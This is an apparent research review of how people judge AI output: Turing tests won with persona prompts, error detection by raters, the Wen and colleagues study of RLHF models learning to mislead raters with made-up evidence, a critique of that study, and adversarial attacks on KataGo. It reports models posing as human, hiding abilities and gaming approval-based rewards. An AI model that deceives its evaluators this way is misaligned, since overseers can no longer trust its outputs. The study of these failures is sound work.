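Both prompts told GPT-4.5 that it was taking part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. They also included recent news and details about the game. The persona prompt added instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. GPT-4.5's win rate was 36 percent without the persona instructions and 73 percent with them.

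Both cases used the same underlying model, with the same knowledge of history and ability to solve equations. If the verdicts had depended on ability, the two win rates would have been about equal, so the verdicts must have depended on something else. The bottom of the table also supports this conclusion, since judges picked GPT-4o and ELIZA as human about equally often, even though GPT-4o can write working software and ELIZA can do little more than rearrange what someone has typed.

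Ability still matters. In Jones and Bergen's earliest study, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), GPT-4's success rate ranged from 6 to 50 percent depending on the prompt. But with the prompt that gave GPT-4 its 50 percent, GPT-3.5, its weaker predecessor, reached only 14 percent. A program has to be good enough to play a persona convincingly. Above that level, success may reveal little about how much better one program is than another. In the 2024 test, GPT-3.5 succeeded 50 percent of the time, not significantly less often than GPT-4.

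Jones and Bergen argue that the prompt does not undermine the pass, because every program needs some instructions and developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. This seems to be a good defense of the claim that GPT-4.5 passed, but it doesn't help anyone infer from the pass what GPT-4.5 can do.

Jones and Bergen also argue that superficial tricks can't be the whole explanation, because the program has to seem more human than the real person beside it. But the real people had no instructions to play a character. Jones and Bergen concede that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who used slang.

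Some of the instructions required the model to hide its abilities, whereas a developer who wanted a competent assistant would ask for the opposite. The prompt for the 2024 test included instructions to make occasional spelling errors and not to be too knowledgeable, especially about languages and mathematics.

### What judges relied on

Jones and Bergen classified what the judges asked in the three-party test and the reasons they gave for their verdicts. Judges made small talk in 61 percent of games, asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences in 50 percent, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. A game could fall into several categories. Some judges said they just had a feeling, but the most common reasons were the witness's language, such as a typo or an informal tone (27 percent), and how the conversation flowed (23 percent).

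Some judges mistook ELIZA for a human for reasons other than inattention. It seemed sarcastic or rude, and they expected an AI to be more polite. It was also too primitive to resemble the AI systems they knew, which they took as a sign that it was a person.

A test in Finland shows that a reasonable cue for spotting a machine, trouble with Finnish, can fail. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to struggle because it had less Finnish text to learn from and because everyday Finnish differs considerably from the formal written language. Each of the 36 judges sent questions to a person and to the model and saw both answers side by side. In their final verdicts, 17 judges were correct (47 percent), 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

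The sample is small. For the 33 judges who reached a decision, the 95 percent confidence interval for accuracy runs from about 35 to 68 percent, so they may have had some real skill. Their mistakes are more informative. Judges explained their choice after each exchange, and in 23 cases they cited colloquial language as a sign of a person. In these cases they were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times.

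Segersven and Henttonen note that language has been the best clue in imitation games between groups of people, because outsiders tend to make mistakes in local speech. The model made no such mistakes, which the judges did not expect of a machine. Judges who instead looked for known limitations of language models were right more often than wrong, although the evidence that this approach helped was weak.

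Segersven and Henttonen had also asked ChatGPT to write the instructions for the imitator. The prompt it wrote gave the goal as "not to appear intelligent or helpful, but to appear credible as an ordinary person", and allowed the imitator to forget details and dodge questions. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggested that models can seem human but may be less able to work out how to do it. ChatGPT's prompt makes that look less true, at least when someone asks the model to work it out.

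### Clues that people missed

People may fail to recognize a machine even when its messages contain plenty of evidence that it is one. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, 786 people worked on tasks in groups of three by text chat for ten minutes. In many groups, one or two members were AI agents, but the researchers did not mention this possibility until after the discussion. Each participant then labeled each teammate as human, AI or "not sure".

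Participants judged 31.7 percent of the AI teammates and 27.6 percent of the human ones to be AI. This gives a $d'$ of 0.117, with a 95 percent confidence interval that just includes zero. The criterion $c$ is about 0.5, or 0.4 without the "not sure" answers, so participants were fairly reluctant to call anyone an AI, as we might expect of people who had no warning. The researchers describe only a slight leaning toward "human", but their measure stays close to neutral whenever $d'$ is near zero.

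A statistical model did far better on the same conversations. In groups of two people and one AI, it picked out the AI 95 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.983, equivalent to a $d'$ of about 3.0. The AI teammates used fewer function words (such as "the" and "of"), a more varied vocabulary and a more positive tone. Participants paid more attention to speed and to whether a teammate sounded scripted. They tended to suspect teammates who replied quickly, although the AI agents were, if anything, slower.

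The comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants, because the researchers had fitted the model to labeled conversations with the same agents. But it shows that the agents behaved quite differently from people. Participants may have partly sensed this, since on average they rated the AI teammates as slightly less human and less trustworthy, though the difference in ratings was too small to help much with their verdicts.

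Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, found a similar gap in Jones and Bergen's conversations. They gave automated judges 557 of the paired transcripts and asked which conversation was with the person. The original judges had been right in 55 percent of these games. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, was right in 78 percent, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, was right in 89 percent.

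The persona prompt lowered human accuracy from 69 to 40 percent and Claude's from 96 to 59 percent, but hardly affected GPTZero, which relies on statistical patterns in the wording. However, GPTZero was right in only 59 percent of the games with ELIZA, which Claude recognized every time. ELIZA is plainly a machine but doesn't write like the models GPTZero is designed to detect. The automated judges also had the advantage of being newer than the programs they judged, and Hager and colleagues suggest that these judges may have seen some of the programs' writing in training.

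### Judges who do well

Some people are much better at recognizing AI than the judges in Jones and Bergen's tests. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired people to label 300 nonfiction articles as human or AI-written. The majority vote of five annotators who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article. It remained accurate even when the researchers had paraphrased the AI's text or tried to make it sound more human. The annotators relied heavily on particular words, but also noticed subtler features that automatic detectors have trouble assessing.

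Voting accounts for part of this success. If five people are each right 93 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority will be wrong about once in 300 articles, though 93 percent would still be excellent for one person.

In Jones and Bergen's tests, by contrast, people who often used chatbots or knew more about language models were no better at spotting them. The length of the text may explain the difference. A reader can examine hundreds of words in an article, but each message in the three-party test could have at most 300 characters. Russell and colleagues also chose people with experience of writing with these models, and people may learn more from that than from general familiarity. Giving Russell's annotators the chat transcripts would help separate these explanations.

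Experience also seemed to help with speech. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded short spoken conversations between 28 people and nine voice systems. They mixed these with conversations between people and with synthetic speech made from written scripts. In an online game, 397 participants listened to the recordings and made 2,968 judgments about whether one of the speakers was a machine. Their judgments were correct about 73 percent of the time. Those most familiar with AI reached 79 percent, compared with 64 percent for the least familiar. None of the voice systems passed, and listeners took them for human 7 to 31 percent of the time, depending on the system.

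Knowing the person the machine imitates may be a bigger advantage. In *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a volunteer provided about ten years of private messages, which the researchers used to make a small language model imitate that person in several ways. Judges saw the volunteer's real answer to a question mixed with the imitations, and ranked them all by how likely each was to be real. Seven friends who had known the volunteer for at least three years put the real answer first most often. Five strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, significantly preferred one of the imitations to the real answer.

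This study had only one volunteer and a dozen judges, who ranked single answers and could not ask questions. But its result fits the small advantage students had over online participants in the three-party test. Students could ask each other about campus life and current slang, although they still chose GPT-4.5 with a persona over a fellow student 69 percent of the time.

### More time and better questions

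Five minutes may be too short for a fair test. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) followed Turing's instructions for the three-player game as closely as they could and set no short time limit. Only one participant mistook the language model, GPT-4, for the person. Participants needed more than five minutes, and Temtsin and colleagues suggest that shorter limits might explain why other models had passed.

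Later results make time alone an unlikely explanation. Jones and Bergen repeated their test with 205 new participants who had to talk for a full 15 minutes, and conversations were nearly three times as long as before. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4.5, won 59 percent of its games with the persona prompt. LLaMa won 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent. The Finnish games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. More capable models and better prompts probably explain much of the difference from GPT-4's result.

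In Jones and Bergen's tests, judges were most accurate when they said something bizarre, such as a string of random letters, or tried a known trick for making a model abandon its instructions, but few judges did either. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Language models have learned from many descriptions of experiences such as falling in love, so they can easily write similar ones.

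Good questions can also stop working. In the 2024 test, judges who asked about human experiences were right 75 percent of the time, and those who asked about logic or mathematics were right 78 percent of the time, both among the better results. These figures don't prove that the questions helped, because better judges may have asked different questions.

Judges also seem to do better when they can choose the questions. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), students who read transcripts of earlier Turing tests were right 48.6 percent of the time, compared with 64.8 percent for the original judges. The students saw the same words but could not follow up on an odd answer or notice how long a reply took. They also came from a different population, which could explain some of the gap. The students called the most successful version of GPT-4 human 78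 percent of the time and real people only 58 percent.

Rahimov and colleagues criticize tests that make the two sides take turns and that limit the length of messages. The three-party test let judges compare a person and a program directly, but it kept both restrictions, so a judge could not interrupt, send three messages in a row or see what the program would do with a long document.

### Passing without being right

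Nobody graded the programs' answers in these tests. Knowledge and reasoning questions came up in only 12 percent of the three-party games, so GPT-4.5 could have answered all of them wrong without changing the other 88 percent of games.

In the other games, wrong answers might even have helped a witness pass as human. Judges' verdicts were among the most accurate when they chose a witness as the human for not knowing something. One judge said an error had made the witness seem more human. This was a sensible way to tell a person from a machine, since language models know more facts than almost any person.

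Failing an imitation test is also weak evidence of incompetence. The voice systems that Li and colleagues tested scored close to people on logical coherence and on remembering what a speaker said earlier. But their rhythm was too regular, they showed little emotion, and they rarely hesitated or said "um", none of which would make the information they give less accurate.

The systems also agreed, apologized and praised too much. One called an ordinary plan for a five-day trip to Korea a "fantastic choice". This habit could help listeners recognize a machine, but it could also be a problem for someone who wants good advice, because a system that praises every plan also praises bad ones.

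## Experiments with raters who must tell right from wrong

People who take a machine's advice usually know that it came from a machine, but they have to decide whether it is right. To measure how well they do this, researchers need outputs whose errors they already know. Some researchers plant errors in correct material, and others use questions with established answers. The signal that raters must detect is now an error, so approving a wrong answer counts as a miss.

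### How many errors raters catch

Experts can be good at finding planted errors. In an experiment by Gertz and colleagues, summarized in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, radiologists checked 200 reports for errors such as omissions, spelling mistakes and confusions between left and right. The most senior readers caught 89.3 percent. Other studies of medical text have found much lower rates, and *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects several of these studies.

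| Raters | Errors | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Senior radiologists | Common errors in radiology reports | 89% |
| Less senior radiologists | The same errors | 80% |
| Twelve radiologists | Missing words | 62% on average (42% to 92%) |
| Clinicians with the source document | Missing information | 50% |
| Physicians reviewing text | Missing information and factual errors | 25% to 33% of each |

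The kind of error probably explains much of this range. A report that places a fracture in the left wrist and later in the right one contradicts itself, so a careful reader can find the mistake without any other information. A reader can't notice that a note leaves out an allergy without knowing that the patient mentioned one. But the physicians in the last row caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so missing information may not be especially hard for people to notice. By contrast, the language models that Fox and colleagues tested as checkers noticed added or altered content far more reliably than omissions.

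These figures are only hit rates, and a physician could reach 100 percent by querying every line of a note. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gives both hit and false alarm rates for people who saw a language model's answers to difficult questions. Participants given no explanation or sources agreed with 67.2 percent of the right answers and 78.2 percent of the wrong ones. They therefore caught 21.8 percent of errors and raised false alarms on 32.8 percent of right answers, which gives a $d'$ of about −0.3, worse than chance.

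The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly in a pilot study, and they attribute the result to that choice. The result therefore doesn't show that people generally prefer false answers, but it does show a kind of error that raters are badly placed to catch. A model that has learned from human writing may repeat a popular misconception, and raters who share the misconception will approve the answer without noticing the error.

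### Confident answers and answers of the right length

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early test of how closely people's approval of an output matches its accuracy. One group of crowdworkers gave 900 outputs an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever standards they thought important. Another group marked whether each output contained any of ten kinds of error. Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each kind lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect.

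The crowdworkers also had trouble judging accuracy separately from other qualities. Some outputs answered a different request from the one shown. Raters marked these outputs as less factual, even though the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Their general impression of an output seems to have influenced their verdicts on particular errors.

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and with uncertainty. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers found too few factual errors overall and missed more of them in assertive answers. By the researchers' count, cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers nevertheless reported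 more errors in the cautious answers.

This looks like a change in the criterion, with a hesitant tone making people readier to report an error whether or not there is one. Sensitivity may have changed too, and overall error rates can't separate the two effects. Answers that seemed more assertive tended to get higher quality scores (the correlation was 0.68), perhaps because assertiveness impressed the raters or because better answers also sound more assertive. If the scores partly reflect the raters being impressed by assertiveness, a developer who trains a model on them will make it sound surer without making it more accurate.

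The models in that study were much weaker than today's, but more recent experiments have also found that presentation affects raters' judgments. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants evaluated right and wrong answers of three lengths. They rejected about 54 percent of medium-length wrong answers, but only 25 to 31 percent of shorter or longer ones. They accepted 71 to 81 percent of right answers, with the highest rate again at medium length.

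These rates correspond to a $d'$ of about 1 for medium answers and at most about 0.4 for the others, so length seems to have affected how well people could tell right from wrong, not just how trusting they were. A short answer may give the reader too little to check, and a long one may make the mistake hard to find, but these explanations are guesses. The estimates are also imprecise, and the interval for the medium wrong answers, 36 to 71 percent, overlaps those for the other lengths.

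Raters may rely more on appearances as the work gets harder. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate several language models over three rounds of increasingly dense tasks. As the tasks got harder, the evaluators relied more on features such as length, formality and the number of citations, and accepted well-written wrong answers. They also tended to mix up criteria such as correctness and relevance, much as Hosking's crowdworkers had. The study was largely qualitative, so it doesn't show how often raters made these mistakes.

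### When errors are rare

Observers also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In classic vigilance experiments, the signals are brief, so a lapse of attention can easily cause a miss. In medical screening, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains, the image stays in view until the reader moves on, but rarity still matters. In North America, only three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer are likely to have it.

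*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* found that clinicians reading mammograms missed more of the same cancers when 1 percent of cases had cancer than when half did. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain this, because the clinicians saw the rare cancers during what they took to be their real work and the common ones in an obvious experiment. False alarms also fell slightly when cancer was rare, though not significantly. This pattern suggests that the clinicians needed stronger evidence to report a cancer when cancer was rare, which is appropriate unless a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

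Adding more raters does not always help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) examined people who label data for AI systems. They too missed more targets when targets were rarer, and in one study they missed over half when 10 percent of items contained a target. Combining several people's verdicts usually reduced misses, but not in that case. If nine raters each miss 40 percent of targets independently, a majority vote misses 27 percent. If each misses 55 percent, the majority vote misses 62 percent, because voting makes the more common verdict even more common.

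The effect has had only limited testing on AI output. In the closest experiment, from *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants checked images in which a mock detector had drawn boxes around letters it supposedly recognized as targets. As the detector became more accurate, participants did better overall but were more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter. They apparently stopped looking carefully inside the boxes after seeing many correct ones.

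No experiment seems to have varied how often a language model's text is wrong and measured how often human raters miss the errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) did something similar with an AI reviewer, which checked financial figures in drafts by another AI. When the researchers told it the true error rate, it looked up more figures as errors became more common. People might do the same, but they also get bored, so the result may not apply to them.

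If the effect carries over, planted-error studies probably overstate how well raters catch errors in ordinary use, because researchers usually plant many errors. A more accurate model would still be an improvement. Suppose its error rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent and raters respond by missing 60 percent of errors, up from 30 percent. The share of outputs that are wrong but approved falls from 3 percent to 0.6 percent. But if the model then breaks down and its error rate returns to 10 percent, 6 percent of its outputs will be wrong but approved until the raters adjust.

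Raters may not adjust quickly when an AI becomes less accurate. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students, over a third of them students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but it was right in 90 percent of the first ten cases, then 60 percent, 50 percent and finally none.

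The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. The AI was wrong in every case in the last block, so they were still following it 42 percent of the time, even though the sound and the picture on the screen no longer matched. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

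Half of the physicians had to classify each sound themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation. This popular safeguard, meant to stop people from simply adopting the machine's answer, did not help. In the last block, this group's final answers were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the recommendation first. The unaided accuracy of the group that classified first had not declined, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation. Their confidence in their own judgment fell faster than their trust in the AI, and some may have concluded that they, rather than the AI, were getting worse.

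### Training a model on approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can reward mistakes that raters miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes errors harder to catch. They had people check a model's outputs from before and after RLHF on tasks with known correct answers.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues recruited 35 experienced readers, including teachers, writers and editors, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but the average passage was about 5,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) and would take roughly 15 minutes to read. The second task used APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Ten students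 with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which version of the model they were checking.

The training used an automatic stand-in for human approval. For the reading questions, Wen and colleagues tried a task-specific reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and a general one trained on votes from a public website for comparing chatbots. For programming, they rewarded the model for programs that passed the two simplest test cases for each problem. This imitated raters in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Passing the two tests also correlated somewhat better with the raters' verdicts (0.59) than actual correctness did (0.49).

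After training, raters approved more of the models' outputs in all three settings, by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the outputs were correct hardly more often. Wen and colleagues calculated how often raters approved a wrong output, using only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. They call this the false positive rate, but if the raters' task is seen as detecting errors, it is a miss rate.

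| Setting | Wrong outputs approved, before | After | Verdicts that were wrong, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the first setting, only 41.5 percent of the raters' verdicts were right after training. About half of the model's answers were correct, so a change in the raters' criterion alone could not have pushed accuracy below about 50 percent. At least for these raters, the arguments for wrong answers must have become slightly more convincing than the arguments for right ones.

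Wen and colleagues considered whether a few gullible raters or a lack of effort could explain the results. Between 71 and 90 percent of raters, depending on the setting, made more errors when judging the trained model, so the problem was widespread. Raters did not try less hard with that model either. Readers used their full three minutes with both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

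A better explanation is how the outputs changed. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which exposed the error. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence more plausible. In one example, it invented economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the rater cited them as a reason to agree. Programs written after training were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, and had fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters looked for first.

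When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead of simulated approval, the models' wrong outputs misled raters far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward was responsible, not reinforcement learning itself.

### The story that the reward model never saw

In 2026 the blog of ICLR, a machine learning conference, published a critique of these findings, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. Lukas Fluri and Aaryan Chandna, advised by Micah Carroll, had intended to build on the experiment. They began by rerunning the training for reading questions with the general reward, and at first they got the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But they noticed that each trained model gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98 percent of the questions.

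The critics found two likely reasons in the original code. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could not check whether an answer was right. The model being trained received only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average length. The critics had GPT-4o compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it classified about 86 to 88 percent of the cut stories as lacking the information needed to answer the question. A model trained this way has little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

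The critics then gave both models the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, and the reward rose too. They found no reward hacking, which they define as the reward going up while true performance goes down.

In a further test, the critics went back to using missing and shortened stories but kept their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as they had expected, but the reward hacking did not return. So access to the story explains the gain in accuracy, but the reward hacking may have disappeared because of the newer model or the added reasoning. This test therefore does not support the claim in the critique's summary that the missing information caused all of the reward hacking.

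The ICLR Blogposts critique reports experiments on only one of the three settings. The task-specific reward model had the same blind spot, so the same doubt applies to its results. For programming, the critics found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short, and that a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. But they doubted that this explained most of the effect.

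They also did not repeat the human study, so we don't know how convincing the corrected model's wrong answers are. The corrected model is still wrong 28 percent of the time. If raters approved 70.2 percent of those wrong answers, as they did with the original trained model, about 20 percent of all its answers would be both wrong and approved. For the original, which was wrong about half the time, the share would be about 35 percent. Fixing the training would therefore help even if the remaining errors were just as persuasive.

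The original authors replied that they had deliberately limited the information, because real raters can't check a long article for every answer either. They also pointed out that training software commonly cuts texts short. They stand by their claim but accept that people may disagree about where to draw the line between intended and unintended deception.

This defense is only partly convincing. A rater with three minutes can't read the whole passage but can search it for a quotation, whereas the reward model had nothing to search. The paper also presented its training as standard practice and did not mention these restrictions.

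The results from human raters still hold. The raters had the full passages, and in all three settings they approved more of the wrong outputs after training than before. This shows that a model can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate, and that careful, paid raters may not notice. It is much less clear that ordinary RLHF would produce such a model or as large an effect. The critics accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in products whose developers optimized for users' feedback.

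### What helps raters

More time is the obvious remedy for raters who can't finish reading, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment by Wen and colleagues with longer limits. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) offers indirect support, since participants with enough time were better at judging whether sources were relevant and trustworthy. Among these participants, however, people who could use a language model throughout scored 34.0 percent on judging trustworthiness, compared with 44.3 percent for people without access. Those with access may have relied on the model instead of examining the sources.

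Letting people look things up seems to help too. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed 560 people nine answers from language models, of which three were accurate, three contained minor falsehoods and three contained major ones. Some participants saw only the answers, some also saw the top three Google results, and others ran a search themselves. Even without search results, people rated the accurate answers highest and the major falsehoods lowest. Both kinds of search lowered the ratings of false answers without lowering those of accurate ones, so they didn't just make people more suspicious of every answer. Only people who searched for themselves also gave accurate answers higher ratings. The participants may have been unusually alert because two thirds of the answers they saw were false.

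Expertise protects raters less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

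| Experience | Correct ratings, normally | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the machine did not mislead them. When it did, experience made a large difference, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right. Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience, though their physicians had varied specialties and many had little or no professional experience.

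Running a program should be a far more reliable check than reading it, but it reveals only the errors that the chosen tests trigger. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test a rater wrote, whereas some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all three to five of the rater's tests. One of these passed only 26.8 percent of the official tests, so it would have had about a 2 percent chance of passing three official tests drawn at random. The raters' tests were simpler, and the training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests. A ready-made set of difficult tests would probably have helped raters more than extra time to write easy ones.

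A model could also help with the checking. GPT-4 caught 82.7 percent of the planted errors in the radiology reports. It took 3.5 seconds per report, while the fastest human reader took 25.1 seconds. If GPT-4 and a senior radiologist missed errors independently, together they would catch about 98 percent. They probably miss some of the same errors, so the real figure would be lower.

Help from a model can also mislead raters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters checked facts with several kinds of assistance. Those who saw the model's verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than unaided raters on cases the model had got wrong. Seeing a debate or only search results made little difference, and some raters may have ignored them. The small effect of search results seems to conflict with the findings of Nahar and colleagues, but their participants rated how accurate an answer seemed,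 so the two tasks may not be comparable.

Showing more than one possible answer may reduce this risk. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions that a model was unsure about. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when its first choice was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant. The average gain over all 122 questions was about 10 points.

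Model-written critiques are also meant to help raters, by pointing out possible flaws in an output. Wen and colleagues note that most research on them has not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. A critique that finds ordinary mistakes might miss the ones that training has made persuasive.

AI assistance can be worthwhile even when it sometimes misleads. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether legal filings met a list of requirements. The AI assistant was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every requirement. Reviewers who used it caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost by following wrong ones. On most requirements, they did better than the assistant alone.

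Cardiologists did well in a similar role. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial in which they worked with AMIE, a medical language model, and reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 percent of its responses. The researchers concluded that the cardiologists identified most of the fabrications, and that their assessments contained fewer errors with AMIE's help. Many of the fabrications were mild, such as assuming a patient's sex. But the 6.5 percent comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any fabrications they missed.

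## Tests that search for failures judges do not meet

Raters can catch an error only if it appears in the outputs they see, and those outputs depend on what people ordinarily ask for. A brittle system may fail only in a situation that nobody has a reason to create. People can then use it for years without seeing the failure, and even thousands of sessions without an error can't rule out a rare failure.

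KataGo, a program for the board game Go, had a failure of this kind. It came out in 2019, and many amateurs and professionals practiced against it and used it to analyze their games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a strategy that beat it almost every time. As far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

Deliberate search can find such a failure much faster than ordinary play. Suppose a failure needs three independent conditions, each of which occurs by chance in 1 session out of 50. All three will occur together in 1 of 125,000 sessions. But a tester who can tell when one condition is in place can keep it and look for the next. Finding all three then takes about 150 tries, or about 50 for each. This works only if the tester can see partial progress.

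### An opponent trained to beat one program

KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program searches possible continuations before choosing a move. Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program in much the same way, except that it played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The attacker could feed any position to KataGo's network to predict the reply, but had no access to the network's internal settings.

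An untrained attacker almost always loses to KataGo, so its results give little information about which moves helped. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the attacker first against weaker versions from earlier in KataGo's training, and switched to a stronger version whenever the attacker won often enough. Later they also let KataGo search more.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first successful attacker won on a technicality by getting KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the rules for computer play. The attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. After Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

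They trained a new attacker against the patched program, using about 14 percent as much computing power as KataGo's training. This attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99 percent, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
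|---|---|---|
| None (patched) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 positions (patched) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 positions (unpatched) | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million positions (unpatched) | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million positions (unpatched) | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. More search helped, but it isn't a practical remedy, because searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move even on high-end home computers.

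Even amateurs beat the attacker at Go. If we calculated its Elo rating only from its games against KataGo, its 97 percent win rate would put it about 600 points above KataGo and far above any human. Elo ratings assume that a player who beats a strong opponent will also beat the players whom that opponent beats. That assumption fails here, and nobody could have learned this from KataGo's rating before it played an opponent like this one.

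People could also copy the strategy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the strategy to beat several leading Go programs.

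People who rely on KataGo's analysis might reasonably assume that a program far stronger than any professional will not make blunders that an amateur would avoid. That mistake would not come from taking KataGo for a human, since it does not imitate people.

### Repairs that stopped only the old attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began adding positions from the ring attack to its training, at first in 0.08 percent of its practice games. The original attacker gradually stopped winning. It won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that searched 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against this network, and the retrained attacker won 47 percent of 400 games even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. It still used a ring, with slight changes.

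In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defense, along with two other defenses. For one, they alternated between training a defender and training an attacker for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the old design had caused the weakness. They trained new attackers against each defense.

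| Defense | Search per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, network from December 2023 | 4,096 positions | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, network from May 2024 | 65,536 positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 positions | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 positions | 78% |

All four attackers in the table used some form of ring. Another attacker exploited a new weakness in the December 2023 network, causing it to give away two stones for no benefit. This attacker won 91 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but did worse against deeper search.

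The defenses did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the defender beat all the earlier attackers. A separate attacker trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power won 81 percent of games at 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent at 4,096.

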